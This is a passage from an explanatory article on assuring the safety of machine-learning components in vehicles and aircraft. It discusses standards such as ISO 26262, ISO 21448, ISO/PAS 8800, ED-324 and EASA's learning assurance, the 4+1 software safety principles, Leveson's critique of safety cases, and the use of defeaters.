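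The filters do not remove this problem, because the aircraft loses its guidance if they reject the images from all three cameras. The hazard analysis classifies both lost guidance and misleading guidance as catastrophic. Filtering helps only if at least one good estimate remains or the aircraft has another way to steer.

The example requirements for the network are even weaker. The network must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway, but the requirements don't specify how accurately, and they omit the aircraft's sideways position. A network that was always wrong by 20 degrees could satisfy them. Paul and colleagues describe one of the requirements as notional and leave its quality outside their study. The example therefore illustrates how to organise an argument, but it would fail the test of intent.

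They also list several questions that engineers would have to answer before using the method on a real aircraft, including how to define an abnormal image, how to test whether a data set is representative, and how to assign a network a failure probability like that of a conventional sensor.

### Standards and rules

Car makers use two established standards that cover different parts of the argument. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or perception is inadequate. Borg and colleagues point out that a system can meet ISO 26262 and still be hazardous. ISO 26262 is mostly about whether components meet S, while ISO 21448 also covers whether S is good enough for the conditions on the road.

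In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive the AI system's safety requirements from those of the vehicle function it is part of, and support them with an assurance argument. AMLAS influenced the guidance. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard, but has to review it after a few years.

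In aviation, SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The industry wants to use machine learning for tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily handle. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility and flight path prediction as examples. The committee first examined whether existing standards suit machine learning, the subject of *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021).

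The committee's main document will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. In slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while the working group's EUROCAE page lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Aircraft developers already use another SAE standard, ARP4754, to pass safety requirements down from the aircraft to its systems and equipment. The new document has to continue this process from the point where a requirement reaches a trained model.

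The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. In its concept paper, which reached a second issue in March 2024, EASA asks developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs well enough on new inputs. Conventional aviation software follows a V-shaped process, down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA's process is W-shaped because developers first prepare data, train the model and verify it, then convert it into software for the aircraft and verify it again.

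Learning assurance starts with requirements passed down from the system to the learned component and a description of the component's own operating conditions, from which developers derive requirements for the data. This explicitly links the system to the component, but engineers must still determine whether those requirements are strict enough. EASA's concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI.

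### Principles under strain

Behind AMLAS is an older set of ideas that its York developers call the 4+1 principles of software safety. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly published them in 2013 for conventional software:

- Safety requirements address the software's contribution to hazards in the system.
- Engineers preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down.
- The software satisfies the requirements.
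- Engineers identify and deal with any hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces.
- Confidence in all this matches the software's contribution to risk.

The principle about hazards is the easiest one to apply to learned components. Failing to detect a pedestrian is equally dangerous whether the detector is a neural network or a hand-written program, so AMLAS can state the component's first requirements without mentioning machine learning.

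Preserving intent is harder for a learned component because the last step turns requirements on behaviour into requirements on data. In SMIRK, one data requirement is that the images show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m. Engineers can check the images against this requirement, but a data set cannot replace a specification of what the network has to do.

Tests against measurable limits can still show that the network satisfies its requirements with some probability. Hazardous behaviour that training introduced by accident is harder to find, for the same reason that innocuity is hard to show. Finding it depends on testing and on lists of known weaknesses.

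Aviation standards require more confidence in conventional software as the possible harm from its failure increases, so they call for more checks and more independence between developers and checkers. This principle is hard to apply to neural networks because nobody has shown how many more images or which additional tests would make a network suitable for a function whose failure would be catastrophic rather than minor.

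### Confirmation bias and defeaters

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She prefers hazard analysis, in which engineers look for ways the system could cause an accident.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that people generally believed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and that this belief had fatally weakened the safety case.

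SMIRK's safety case has some of the features that worry Leveson. Borg and colleagues required the data to contain both positive and negative examples, partly to pre-empt questions from safety assessors, although they say that training a detector usually meets this requirement automatically. Representatives of the organisations that developed SMIRK carried out the formal inspections. The researchers tested SMIRK on a regular grid of scenarios instead of searching for collisions, a search they plan to try later.

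Defenders of safety cases can reply that a developer who only follows a standard is just as prone to bias, and that critics can at least challenge a written argument. The conflict in SMIRK's operating conditions is visible because its developers published those conditions. Even Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. AMLAS also requires verification data from people with an adversarial mindset.

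These replies work only if somebody outside the project has the time and access to criticise the argument. A safety case provides little protection if it is several hundred pages long and only its authors understand it.

One way to build criticism into the argument is to attach defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, distinguish doubts about the claim, the evidence and the inference from one to the other. Engineers can turn these into templates and complete them for every step of a safety case:

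| What the doubt concerns | Template | Example for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | "The claim is false if …" | … the component cancels braking for a pedestrian in unusual clothing. |
| The evidence | "The evidence is unreliable because …" | … the test images come from the same simulator as the training images. |
| The inference | "The evidence could be right and the claim wrong because …" | … the network could meet its limits on misses and never recognise one pedestrian in 100. |

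Developers then have to rule out each defeater with further evidence, weaken the claim, or state that the doubt remains. Ruling out the doubt about the inference, for example, would require results for each pedestrian over a whole encounter instead of a rate per image. Paul and colleagues report that Späth and others have used defeaters to assess doubts about the Overarching Properties of three machine-learning systems.

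Listing defeaters only partly addresses Leveson's objection. If the people who wrote the safety case also choose the defeaters, they may choose ones they can easily answer. Even an honest list contains only the doubts somebody thought of, so it is more convincing when assessors who gain nothing from the system's approval can add to it.
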